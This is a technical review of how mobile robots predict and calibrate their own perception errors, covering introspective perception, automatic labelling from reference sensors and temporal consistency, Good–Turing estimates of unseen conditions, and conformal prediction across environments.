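A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. On the near images in the *ICONIC-444* (2026) dataset, which resemble familiar ones, the detection method GRAM caught an average of 64% of unfamiliar images when the threshold let 95% of familiar images pass, and 45% when it let 99% pass. If 1 image in 1,000 were unfamiliar, the share of alarms that were correct would rise only from 1.3% to 4.3%.

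Combining several frames can help more. In the example with 1.9% precision, suppose the robot reacts only after three alarms in a row and every failure lasts at least three frames. If the detector's errors were independent from frame to frame, the robot would still catch 86% of failures, and 87% of its reactions would be responses to real failures. The actual gain would be smaller because real errors are not independent. For example, a new carpet can trigger false alarms for as long as it is in view.

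How precise an alarm must be depends on what the system does in response. At a precision of 1.9%, there are about 53 false alarms for each correct one, so responding is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 53 times as much harm when the alarm is correct as it causes when the alarm is false. For a drone, an emergency landing would rarely meet this condition, but slowing down or checking a second sensor might. Sinha and colleagues recommend judging an alarm by whether the whole system is about to perform badly, using information from all its sensors. A drone can ignore a strange image of the ground if its other sensors show that its height and position are safe.

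The easiest response to an alarm is to save the frame for later labelling and retraining. Reviewers would find a failure in about one of every 54 flagged frames, compared with one in 1,000 randomly chosen frames. But if the alarm responds only to unfamiliar inputs, the saved frames will contain few failures on familiar ones, such as the dark edges of walls. Engineers can find those by also saving a random sample of frames that raised no alarm.

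## Training an error predictor on data from the deployment environment

A saved frame can help train an error predictor only if it has a label that records whether, or by how much, the model was wrong. A camera running at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, far more than people can label. *Introspective perception* computes these labels from the robot's own recordings, so engineers can train the error predictor on data from the places where the robot works.

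### Error predictors trained before deployment

The method grew out of a general warning system for computer vision. In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) ran several vision systems on labelled images, recorded their accuracy on each image, and trained a simple model to predict that accuracy from the image alone. The model used the same 14 generic features, such as colour and texture, whether the task was to label regions, find vanishing points or predict how memorable a picture is. Its warnings beat chance on all three tasks. Where a vision system had its own confidence score, that score was often better than the model's, but adding the two scores together worked better than either alone.

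Zhang and colleagues mainly studied familiar but difficult images, but one of their experiments involved a shift. They applied classifiers for attributes, such as "wearing sunglasses", to categories that were absent from the classifiers' training data. They trained the warning system on errors from some of these new categories and tested it on others. On most of the datasets, it predicted errors better than the classifiers' own confidence did, which they attribute to its training on this kind of failure.

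*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to a drone that flew through forest using a single forward camera. A network used the current image and the motion between recent images to predict how badly the drone's depth software would misjudge which flight paths were clear. The training set came from 60,000 images recorded in summer and winter. Whenever the predicted chance of failure exceeded 0.5, the drone moved without rotating for three seconds to get a better view. It flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to intervene. The network also flagged open ground, which was absent from its training data, but this is a single example, not a detection rate.

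Rabiee and Biswas object that such methods need enough labelled failures before deployment. That is fair, but Daftry and colleagues already obtained their labels automatically, by comparing the single camera with a stereo pair on the same drone. Introspective perception adds label collection during ordinary use, a second source of labels based on consistency over time, and predictions for each part of an image.

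### The perception function and its errors

In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas describe any perception algorithm as a function F:

x̂_t = F(z_t, ŷ_{t−1}).

Here z_t stands for the sensor readings at time t, ŷ_{t−1} for any earlier estimates that the algorithm uses, and x̂_t for its output. If the algorithm tracks pedestrians, z_t is the current image, ŷ_{t−1} includes their previous positions, and x̂_t contains their new positions. The output differs from the true state x_t by an error δx_t:

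x̂_t = x_t ⊕ δx_t, where δx_t follows the distribution φ(z_t, y_{t−1}).

For a distance, ⊕ is ordinary addition. The distribution φ depends on the input, so it may be narrow for a brick wall and wide for a puddle. The error predictor, called the *introspection function*, takes the same inputs as F and outputs an estimate of φ. Training adjusts its weights to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the distributions of predicted and recorded errors. If the stereo software reported a false obstacle at 30 of 100 similar reflections, the best prediction for such a reflection is a 30% chance of a false obstacle.

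The versions that work predict less than a full distribution. For depth estimation, the network predicts the chances that an estimate is much too near, roughly right or much too far. For localisation, it predicts only the size of the error.

F need not be a learned model. In their obstacle-avoidance experiments, Rabiee and Biswas trained error predictors for two stereo algorithms that calculate depth from geometry. In one scene, both algorithms reported a false obstacle at a reflection, but only one missed a wall without texture. The error predictors were correct for both algorithms at both places, so they had learned the weaknesses of each algorithm, not just which images are hard in general.

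### Labels from a better sensor or a slower algorithm

Suppose a second perception function F′ gives a more accurate estimate x̂′_t of the same state. If x̂′_t is close to the truth, the difference between the two outputs is a sample of F's error:

x̂_t ⊖ x̂′_t is distributed approximately as φ(z_t, y_{t−1}).

F′ may use a depth camera or a laser scanner. It may also be an algorithm that reconstructs the scene from the same images after the drive, because it is too slow to run live. Only a few robots in a fleet need the expensive sensor, because engineers can copy the trained error predictor to the others.

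For example, if the stereo software estimates that a point is 4.0 metres away and the depth camera measures 2.5 metres, the error is 4.0 − 2.5 = +1.5 metres. With a threshold of 1 metre, this is a missed obstacle, because the software reports free space where there is a surface. An estimate of 1.2 metres would give an error of −1.3 metres, a false obstacle like those at the puddle. An estimate of 2.9 metres would count as correct. The training program stores the label with the patch of the image around the point.

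The small wheeled robot used a simpler comparison. For each point in a grid on the floor ahead, both systems checked whether the area within 10 centimetres was free.

| Depth camera | Stereo software | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | Correctly free |
| Free | Obstacle | False obstacle |
| Obstacle | Free | Missed obstacle |
| Obstacle | Obstacle | Correct obstacle |

Driving a total of 1.4 kilometres produced about 6 million labelled patches. Rabiee and Biswas also estimated this error predictor's own uncertainty, using 20 passes with Monte Carlo dropout. Ignoring the 30% of predictions with the highest uncertainty raised its accuracy by 6 percentage points, to over 96%. But the test set contained no new terrain, so the experiment does not show whether this uncertainty rises on unfamiliar ground.

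Errors in the reference cause errors in the labels. If the depth camera also measured 4.0 metres in the example above, the program would label the missed obstacle as a correct estimate, and the error predictor would learn to predict that estimates for such patches are correct. Labels can also be missing. Sunlight disturbs the infrared camera in the sensor that Rabiee and Biswas used, so they could train outdoors only when there was little sun. This excluded low sun on wet ground, one of the conditions in which stereo cameras perform worst. Using a slower algorithm as the reference would not help there, because it would use the same washed-out pixels, but a laser scanner might.

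### Labels from consistency over time

The second source of labels compares the robot's estimates at different times. Let H be the function that converts a state at an earlier time into the state it implies now, for example by taking the robot's movement into account. Software that processes a sequence of images usually revises its earlier estimates as new images arrive. If the revised estimate of the earlier state, x̂*, is close to the truth, then

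x̂_t ⊖ H(x̂*) is distributed approximately as φ(z_t, y_{t−1}).

Rabiee and Biswas use this for visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which works out a camera's path and a map of its surroundings by following distinctive points from image to image. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 500 pixels. A mark on the floor 5 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right appears 500 × 1/5 = 100 pixels right of the image centre. After the robot drives forward 1 metre, the mark is 4 metres ahead and should appear at 500 × 1/4 = 125 pixels. If the software finds it there, the error is zero. If the point is instead a corner of the robot's own shadow, it moves forward with the robot and stays at 100 pixels, so its error is −25 pixels. The error predictor can learn from such errors that shadows are unreliable, without anyone listing them as a problem.

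This calculation depends on the robot's estimated movement, which the software derives from the features. If most features lie on the shadow, the software may estimate that the robot has not moved, which would make the shadow seem reliable and the floor unreliable. In *IV-SLAM*, Rabiee and Biswas (2020) therefore compare the estimated position with one from a laser scanner and discard frames in which the two clearly disagree. They argue that consistency over time makes a better sensor unnecessary in principle, but their experiments used one for this check. The sensor only has to give a rough position, which is less demanding than measuring each feature's error directly.

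The check also removes the frames in which localisation was failing, which are the ones the error predictor should eventually warn about. Rabiee and Biswas reply that severe failures are rare, but the small errors that lead to them are common. The shadow appears in many frames where other features keep the position accurate, and the error predictor can learn from those. This argument is convincing for causes that also occur in a mild form. If a cause, such as a light going out, usually affects the whole image, few usable labels remain.

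*Failing to Learn* (2017) had already used consistency to find objects that a car's detector misses. A tracking program predicts where a vehicle seen in earlier frames should be now, and if the detector finds nothing there, the program records a possible miss. The method also flags objects detected in only one of two stereo images. A classifier then predicts which of these inconsistencies are real errors. An object that the detector misses in every frame and in both images causes no inconsistency, so this method cannot find it.

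### Results for localisation

The localisation version predicts a score c between 0 and 1 for every pixel, with higher scores for less reliable regions. The SLAM software takes fewer features from high-scoring regions and limits the influence of those it takes. The penalty for a feature's error grows with the square of the error up to a threshold, and linearly above it. The threshold is 7.82 × (1 − c)/(1 + c), which is 7.82 for c = 0, 2.61 for c = 0.5 and 0.41 for c = 0.9. A feature on the shadow therefore cannot pull the estimated position far from the true one.

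Rabiee and Biswas added the error predictor to ORB-SLAM, a widely used SLAM program, and compared this version with the original. Translation error is the error in the estimated movement divided by the distance travelled.

| Test data | Translation error, original | Translation error, with error predictor | Distance between failures, original | Distance between failures, with error predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
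| Campus robot (over 7 km) | 9.20% | 5.85% | 357 m | 621 m |
| Simulated car (over 60 km) | 18.20% | 12.25% | 313 m | 450 m |
| EuRoC (indoor drone) | 5.64% | 4.74% | One failure in all | One failure in all |
| KITTI (car) | 0.77% | 0.77% | No failures | No failures |

The gains were large on the campus and in the simulator, where the researchers had deliberately included reflections, glare, shadows and moving objects. On KITTI, a standard driving dataset with few such difficulties, the change was negligible. On EuRoC, one of the 11 recordings accounted for about 70% of the total improvement, and the new version was slightly worse on four others.

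The error figures may understate the benefit because they cover only the stretches where the software kept track of its position. The original version lost track more often, so its average leaves out more of its hardest stretches. However, the new version failed more often on two simulated routes with fast turns. It rejected unreliable features on the asphalt but could not find enough others to replace them.

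Rabiee and Biswas recorded the campus data over one week and split them by drive, so that the training and test sets both covered all the conditions. They split the stereo data in the same way. The results on these real-world data therefore support training an error predictor for conditions the robot has already recorded, but they don't show how well it would work in new ones.

### Does collecting data everywhere prevent unfamiliar inputs?

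Rabiee and Biswas's error predictor can fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, but they argue that collecting data automatically in every deployment environment "ensures that the occurrence of OOD observations is minimized". This should help to some extent, because the labels take little effort to produce and the training set can therefore include many places and seasons that a hand-labelled set would leave out.

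The labels also reflect conditional shift, which can't be detected from the inputs alone. If someone knocks one of the robot's stereo cameras, for example, the stereo depths no longer agree with the depth camera's. The labels from the next drive record these larger errors, and retraining the predictor can account for them. A robot that has a copy of the error predictor but no depth camera can't collect these labels, so its predictions would not change after the same accident.

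The word "ensures" is too strong, however. When a robot first drives through a new building, nobody has yet trained the predictor on data from that building. Even a familiar building may flood for the first time or get a new floor covering. The automatic labels also cover only conditions in which the reference works. In the infrared example, more driving in strong sunlight would add images to the logs but no reliable labels.

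Rabiee and Biswas never varied the number of environments in the training data while keeping the amount of data constant, so we don't know how quickly their error predictor improves in unfamiliar environments as robots visit more environments. How many environments would be enough is a separate statistical question.

### A test in a held-out neighbourhood

In one experiment, Rabiee and Biswas tested the error predictor in an environment absent from training. They used a simulator and replaced the geometric stereo software with GA-Net, a deep network that estimates depth from two images. They trained GA-Net and the error predictor in a simulated city, then tested both on new routes through the same city under the same weather conditions, and in a residential neighbourhood. They counted a depth error of more than 1 metre as a failure.

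The baselines were a deep ensemble of three networks and Monte Carlo dropout with three passes. Both had one variance setting tuned to the training data. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the city and the second is for the neighbourhood. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R).

| Method | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | F1 | Failures caught | False alarms |
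|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error predictor | −0.872 → −0.806 | 0.687 → 0.652 | 80% → 74% | 5% → 11% |
| Deep ensemble | −0.818 → −0.770 | 0.720 → 0.720 | 74% → 72% | 4% → 6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.785 → −0.750 | 0.626 → 0.672 | 67% → 72% | 7% → 9% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published precision, recall and F1, which appear to be averages over failures and correct estimates. An untuned version of dropout flagged almost nothing, so its scores imply that about 2.5% of pixels were failures in the city and 4.7% in the neighbourhood. Combining these shares with the published averages gives the number of failures each method caught and the number of correct pixels it flagged.

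The error predictor kept the best negative log-likelihood in the neighbourhood, but it also lost the most, 0.066 compared with 0.049 for the ensemble. Its lead over the ensemble shrank by a third. (The negative values suggest that they use probability densities, so their order is easier to interpret than their size.)

The main change was that the error predictor's false alarm rate doubled. It still caught slightly more failures than the ensemble, but it flagged almost twice as many correct pixels. The ensemble's false alarms also rose after the move, but its F1 held steady, partly because failures had become more common, which raises precision. Dropout overtook the error predictor on F1.

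The ensemble may have lost less because it used the recorded errors to set only one number. The error predictor fitted a whole network to them and could learn details specific to the city. The ensemble and dropout also depended on labelled data, because they missed nearly all failures in the neighbourhood when they weren't tuned on it.

Rabiee and Biswas also averaged three error predictors to test whether an ensemble would be more reliable in the new environment. Averaging barely improved the negative log-likelihood, to −0.808. The ensemble caught 79% of failures, but its false alarms rose to 13%.

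Rabiee and Biswas conclude that their method also predicts errors well on out-of-distribution data. It still caught about three quarters of the failures, which is encouraging, but the test used only one held-out environment, with the same simulated cameras and graphics. Testing in a different neighbourhood could reverse the small differences between methods. A real robot may also face larger changes, such as a new camera or the first snow.

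The error predictor takes 17 milliseconds per image and 17 MB of memory, compared with 245 milliseconds and 222 MB for the ensemble. The robot must also run the depth network. If that takes a third of the ensemble's time, the total is about 99 milliseconds, which is still about 2.5 times as fast as the ensemble.

### Planning routes in new buildings

An earlier paper, *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021), tested error prediction on a real robot in places where it had not trained. The robot used predicted depth errors to choose routes. Its system first marks the image patches where the stereo software is likely to be wrong. A second pair of networks receives only these patches and predicts whether the robot will get stuck or collide. The labels for this second stage depend partly on a human operator, who has to signal when navigation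 fails.

The planner stores a probability of failure for each section of the route map and updates it after each pass. If p is the probability predicted from the latest images, the new log odds are

l_t = ln(p / (1 − p)) + l_{t−1} − l_0,

where l_0 is the starting value. Suppose every corridor starts with a 1% chance of failure and the networks predict 70% for one of them. After the first pass, the stored probability is 70%, and after a second pass with the same prediction it is 99.8%. The robot can therefore avoid a dangerous corridor before it has ever failed there. A repeated false prediction would close a safe corridor just as quickly, since the formula treats the two predictions as independent evidence.

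The comparison method only counted past failures in each section of the map, so it could avoid a place only after failing there. The table shows how many navigation tasks each method completed. All the test environments were separate from the training environments.

| Test environment | Tasks | Completed with error prediction | Completed with failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor maze, real robot | 11 | 100% | 73% |
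| Whole floor of a building, real robot | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% |

The samples are small. Even after 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Still, these results are better evidence of transfer to new places than the localisation results, because the robot had not trained in the test buildings.

Another test in the simulator suggests why the transfer worked. Rabiee and colleagues trained another network to predict navigation failures directly from the whole image. It did about as well as their full system in the training environment but much worse in a new one. Depth errors seem to look alike even in places that look different. The full system correctly predicted more than 70% of each type of failure in the new simulated environment, and most of its mistakes involved causes that looked very different from the training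 examples. Transfer therefore depends on whether the causes of failure are familiar, and they may all be familiar even in a new building.

*Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) applies a similar idea to shorter movements. Its planner rejects paths near parts of the image where it estimates the perception model is unreliable. If no safe path remains, the vehicle backs up and turns away.

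### Blind spots shared by both networks

An error predictor is of little use if it fails on the same inputs as the model it checks. This risk is limited for geometric stereo software, because it has no training data and its errors come from violated assumptions, such as the assumption that surfaces are not reflective. The risk is greater for GA-Net, because it and the error predictor are both neural networks that receive the same images and learn from the same places.

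Rabiee and Biswas reply that the two networks have different tasks. A dark image may not contain enough information to estimate depth, but it is much easier to recognise that the image is too dark. Zhang and colleagues had answered a related objection, that anyone who can predict a system's failures could have built a better system. They pointed out that knowing an answer is wrong often doesn't help much in finding the right one, especially when there are many possible answers, as in labelling every pixel of an image.

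Both replies explain how an error predictor can succeed where the main model fails, but the one by Rabiee and Biswas covers only aleatoric uncertainty, where the input lacks information. Suppose the neighbourhood has glass bus shelters and the city has none. The image of a shelter may be sharp and well lit, but neither network has an example to learn from, so the error predictor may treat the shelter as ordinary background. In the neighbourhood test, the share of depth failures that the error predictor missed rose from about 20% to 26%, which gives some idea of the size of the problem.

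The training procedure may have added to the problem. Rabiee and Biswas trained GA-Net and the error predictor on the same part of the city data, so the predictor learned from errors on GA-Net's own training images. Lahlou and colleagues avoid this defect by using held-out data. Engineers can also avoid it with deployment data if they record the errors on each new drive before they retrain the depth network on that drive. The simulated test did not include this step, so it may understate how well the method could work in practice.

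### Later systems that learn from robot logs

Later work has extended automatic labelling to other sensors. *UNRealNet* (Triest, Fan and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to predict terrain features from single scans by a cheaper laser sensor, using detailed scans of the same rough terrain instead of human labels. The network beat conventional mapping methods by up to 40%. It learns both the correct output and its uncertainty from the detailed scans, whereas introspective perception leaves the original algorithm unchanged and predicts its errors.

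People can supply labels where no better sensor is available. In *iTeach* (2024), a person walks with the robot, wearing a headset that shows how the robot has divided the scene into objects. When the person notices a mistake, they move the objects apart while the robot records a video of 5 to 10 seconds. They then label only the last frame, and software carries the labels back to the earlier frames, where the objects were still hard to separate. This method can find errors that are consistent across all sensors and over time, which automatic comparisons miss. But it covers only the places where a person goes with the robot, and it uses the labels to retrain the perception model rather than to train an error predictor.

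Other systems help engineers use failures already in the logs. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes a method that generates an explanation for each recorded failure and groups similar explanations. Engineers can then collect more data on a common type of failure or monitor for it. The method starts from recordings of failures, so engineers still need a way to detect them.

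*RoboMonitor* (2026) uses unlabelled logs to reduce the number of labels needed. It first trains a network on 25 hours of recordings from 12 handling tasks, without any information about failures, and then on labelled examples from four tasks to recognise failure and completion. Two of the four tasks were absent from the unlabelled logs, but all four had labelled examples, so this does not test the network on tasks without labels. The network monitors whether the robot completes its task, not whether the robot's perception is correct.

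Error predictors for driving increasingly use the perception network's internal features as input instead of the raw image, as in *LFA* (2026), which predicts object detectors' errors. The same kind of features can also be used to check separately for unfamiliar inputs. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier work that attached two monitors to the same fixed network. A density model detected new scenarios well, while a model trained on recorded errors was better at predicting errors. Engineers could use the density model to decide where to collect data next and the error model to issue warnings in places the data already cover.

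## How many environments the data must cover

An *environment* is a setting of use, such as one place, device or season, whose data are collected under similar conditions. At 30 frames per second, a robot can record a million frames of one street in just over nine hours. The frames all show the same paving and shopfronts, and each is nearly identical to the one before. Sinha and colleagues point out that inputs within a single robot task are correlated over time, which violates the usual statistical assumption that examples are drawn independently.

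Suppose an engineer wants to know the robot's average depth error across all the streets of a city. In this invented example, the average error varies between streets with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and individual frames vary around their street's average with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the engineer records m frames on each of k streets, the variance of the estimate is

0.3²/k + 0.5²/(km).

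More frames reduce only the second term, while more streets reduce both.

| Data | Total frames | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 street, 1,000 frames | 1,000 | 0.30 m |
| 1 street, 1,000,000 frames | 1,000,000 | 0.30 m |
| 20 streets, 100 frames each | 2,000 | 0.07 m |
| 100 streets, 20 frames each | 2,000 | 0.03 m |

The million frames describe one street very precisely, but they contain no information about how streets differ. An uncertainty estimator needs that information to be reliable on a new street. Data from more environments help by covering some previously unseen conditions and by letting the engineer measure how much the errors vary between environments.

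### The chance that the next condition is new

Suppose a fleet of robots makes 1,000 trips in different places, and an engineer classifies each trip by its main condition, such as wet tiles or low sun through a glass door. Forty conditions occur exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next trip has a condition not yet seen is the number of conditions seen exactly once divided by the number of trips, here 40/1,000, or 4%.

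This works because any one of the 1,000 trips could have come last. Its condition would then have been new only if none of the other 999 trips had it, which is true of exactly 40 trips. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, give the exact relation behind this argument: the expected unseen share after n cases equals the expected number of types seen once in n + 1 cases, divided by n + 1.

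Conditions missing from the data can cause a large share of failures even if they occur on only 4% of trips. If the robot's depth estimates fail on 2% of trips with familiar conditions and 30% of trips with new ones, the new conditions cause 38% of all failures. If the error predictor catches 80% of failures in familiar conditions but only 30% in new ones, it catches 61% overall. Halving the share of trips with new conditions to 2% would raise this to 68%.

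The amount of data needed to halve it depends on how common the rare conditions are. If condition j has probability p_j, the expected unseen share after n independent cases is

Σ_j p_j (1 − p_j)ⁿ,

because each condition contributes its own probability multiplied by the chance that all n cases missed it. Suppose the probabilities fall as the inverse square of rank, so that the second most common condition is a quarter as likely as the first, and the third a ninth as likely. For large n, the sum is then about 0.69/√n. The unseen share is 2.2% after 1,000 cases and 1.1% after 4,000, so four times the data only halves it. Reducing it to 0.1% would take about 480,000 cases.

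Other rates of decline give very different results:

| Probability falls with rank as | Unseen share left after quadrupling the data | Data needed to halve the unseen share |
|---|---|---|
| 1/rank³ | 40% of what it was | 2.8 times |
| 1/rank² | 50% | 4 times |
| 1/rank^1.5 | 63% | 8 times |
| 1/rank^1.25 | 76% | 32 times |

An engineer can use the Good–Turing estimate without knowing which row of the table applies. But no estimator of the unseen share has a relative error that goes to zero for every possible distribution as the data grow. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a new proof of this. When probabilities fall as a power of the rank, as in the table, the Good–Turing estimate's relative error does go to zero, but slowly. With inverse-square probabilities, halving the error takes about 16 times as many cases.

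Counting frames instead of trips would make the estimate useless. A puddle stays in view for perhaps 100 frames, so hardly any condition on the street would appear in exactly one of the million frames. The estimate would be close to zero, even if half of the conditions on the next street were new. Ben-Hamou and colleagues' formula assumes independent cases, and separate trips to different places are much closer to independent than consecutive frames are.

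The result also depends on how finely the engineer divides conditions into types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the Good–Turing idea from types never seen to types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. One test used motion-sensor recordings of two people, cut into 1,533 overlapping five-second windows. Dividing the windows by activity gave 14 types, adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity as well gave 78. The share of cases in types with too few examples rose with each division. With a still finer division of wearable-sensor data, about 95% of cases belonged to types with fewer than five examples.

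The 95% is therefore largely a result of the chosen division, and does not mean that a model would fail on 95% of cases. Separating two conditions makes sense for an uncertainty estimator only if its errors differ between them. For example, it may be worth separating carpets by reflectivity but not by colour. The example of the two people also shows that 1,533 windows can come from only two environments.

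### Rare events in automated driving

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, applies similar reasoning to road testing in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He considers a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. Its developers drive a billion test miles, see about 1,000 surprises, and fix the cause of each one. How much this helps depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

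| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | All, about 10 times each | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Far more than before, if every fix works | 1.01 million |

The Good–Turing estimate can distinguish these two cases even if developers don't know the number of kinds. The estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is the share of surprises so far that are the only one of their kind. With 100 kinds, almost none of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of its kind, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would be, so the estimate would be about 99%. Developers could calculate this from their own incident records before deciding whether to keep testing and fixing.

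Koopman's figures are illustrative, and the slides have a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", the term for the second case. In practice, some causes of failure are common and others are extremely rare. The calculation also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. An error predictor that learns to recognise reflections may handle puddles, polished stone and glass doors after training on only one of them. This may be why Rabiee and colleagues' route-planning robot succeeded in new buildings. In a short post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman also accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help.

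A situation can be new even when everything in it is familiar. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. The car should stop for both signs, but at the fixed one it should continue when the way is clear, while at the other it should wait until the worker turns the sign. A training set may contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs but no worker holding a sign, and counting objects would not reveal the gap. Koopman adds that the world keeps changing and that retraining on a known problem sometimes fails to fix it. On this view, developers cannot collect every rare case, so the car must recognise when it needs help. This is difficult because learned models tend to be overconfident in these cases.

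### Calibrating across environments

The second use of additional environments is to decide how wide error bars should be, which doesn't require the next environment to look familiar. If errors in earlier environments were sometimes large, an engineer can make the error bars wide enough to cover errors in a new environment as large as those in most earlier ones.

Suppose the engineer gives each environment a single score, such as the 95th percentile of depth error across its frames. If the next environment comes from the same process as the k earlier ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all k + 1 scores, so the chance that it is the highest is 1/(k + 1).

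| Earlier environments | Chance that the next score is no higher than the highest so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

This is conformal prediction with environments in place of individual examples. For 95% coverage, the engineer uses the score at position 0.95 × (k + 1) in the ranking, rounded up. With 18 environments, the position is 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores, so the bound is infinite. More frames from the same 18 environments would not make it finite. With 19 environments, the position is exactly 19, and the worst environment sets the bound. With 39, the position is 38, so a single extreme environment no longer determines the width of every error bar. The model must not have trained on any of these environments, so the engineer needs others for training.

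Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, draw one example at random from each group and compute its score. Their guarantee applies to one random example from a new group. Their regression method needs more than 19 groups for a useful 95% interval, and a version that sets the lower and upper limits separately needs 39. Because a single draw ignores most of the data, they also average over many draws. Averaging makes the intervals much more stable but weakens the formal guarantee from 95% to 90%. In their simulations, coverage still stayed close to the intended level.

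An average coverage of 95% is possible if the error bars contain every true depth in half of the buildings and only 90% in the other half, so an operator with a robot in one of the worse buildings would not get the promised 95%. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) therefore also offers a guarantee about whole environments: with a chosen probability, such as 95%, the error bars contain at least 95% of the true values in the new environment.

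Their basic method has four steps:

1. Divide the environments at random into two groups, and train the model on the first group.
2. In each environment of the second group, record the model's errors and find the 95% error level.
3. Rank these levels and take the one at position 0.95 × (k + 1), rounded up, where k is the number of environments in the second group.
4. Attach this value, as ±, to every prediction in the new environment.

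Step 2 uses the same rounding rule within each environment, so it needs at least 19 labelled examples from each. A total of 361 frames, 19 from each of 19 buildings, is therefore enough for a finite bound, but even a million frames from one building would not be enough. The 361 frames are in addition to the data used to train the model.

The stated 95% is an average over all the sets of environments the engineer might have collected. If the bound is the highest score among 19 environments, about 14% of such sets would give a bound that more than a tenth of new environments exceed. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of new environments will exceed the highest score, an engineer needs 59 environments.

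### When the next environment is not like the earlier ones

These guarantees require the new environment to be exchangeable with the earlier ones. This is a weaker requirement than exchangeability of individual frames, because each building can have its own conditions, including its own relation between images and depths. The guarantees therefore still hold under a conditional shift, such as a slightly turned camera, if similar shifts occurred at the same rate among the earlier environments.

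But the assumption often fails. A company may start with modern offices near its headquarters and later sell robots to warehouses. It may record all its buildings in summer and then operate through the winter, or fit a new camera to the whole fleet. In each case, the next environment differs systematically from the earlier ones, and collecting more environments like the earlier ones doesn't restore the guarantee. Twenty buildings also don't count as 20 independent environments if they share an architect, a floor covering and a cleaning schedule. If the company plans to expand to new campuses, it is safer to count campuses than buildings.

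The 95% guarantee also doesn't hold within every type of environment, so one type, such as buildings with glass walls, could account for nearly all the failures. Duchi and colleagues show that no one can guarantee coverage for each particular environment without further assumptions.

A few labelled examples from the new environment can make the intervals more useful. Duchi and colleagues use a few labelled examples from each environment to estimate how difficult it is, and divide its errors by this estimate before ranking them. They then multiply the resulting bound by the new environment's estimate, so an easy building gets narrow intervals even if some earlier buildings were difficult. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes related work on predicting the remaining outcomes in a group when some are already known.

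### Calibrating on rows instead of whole engines

Lawal and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring environments during calibration. They used simulated jet engine records, in which each row describes one engine after one operating cycle, to predict how many cycles the engine had left. In one version, they set aside whole engines to calibrate the intervals. In the other, they set aside random rows, so the model had usually trained on other rows from the same engines. They tested both versions on new engines, with no shift in conditions or faults.

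The table gives averages over ten runs. Worst-band coverage is the coverage in the range of remaining life where it was lowest, and width is a fraction of the full range of the predicted quantity.

| Method | Coverage, engines → rows | Worst-band coverage, engines → rows | Width, engines → rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic conformal prediction | 0.96 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.78 | 0.66 → 0.50 |
| CQR | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.54 → 0.48 |
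| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.80 | 0.74 → 0.52 |
| Weighted CQR | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.54 → 0.49 |

Calibrating on rows reduced coverage by 2 to 6 percentage points before rounding, and by up to 12 points in the worst band. The model predicts more accurately for engines it has trained on, so the recorded errors were too small and the intervals too narrow. The narrower intervals would have looked like an improvement to an engineer who tested on random rows, because those rows would have come from the same engines.

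The loss is moderate because the new engines closely resembled the old ones. Streets and buildings may differ much more, so the same mistake would cause a larger loss. The mistake is also easy to make with an error predictor. If an engineer trains a depth network on every second frame of a drive and records its errors on the frames in between, the network has already seen almost the same images. The error predictor then learns from smaller errors than the network would make on a new street.

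### Experiments with different numbers of environments

Dunn and colleagues varied the number of groups in simulations. In one, they used between 5 and 1,000 groups. They drew a different average for each group and 100 values around it, then tested 90% intervals on a value from a new group.

A method that pooled the groups' distributions covered less than 90% of new values with about 35 groups or fewer, and about 90% with more. The methods that draw one value per group usually covered more than 90% when there were few groups, because their intervals were wider than necessary, and close to 90% when there were many. The pattern was similar with 40 or 1,000 values per group instead of 100, so the number of groups mattered much more than the amount of data in each. However, the data followed simple bell curves, and the new group always came from the same process as the others.

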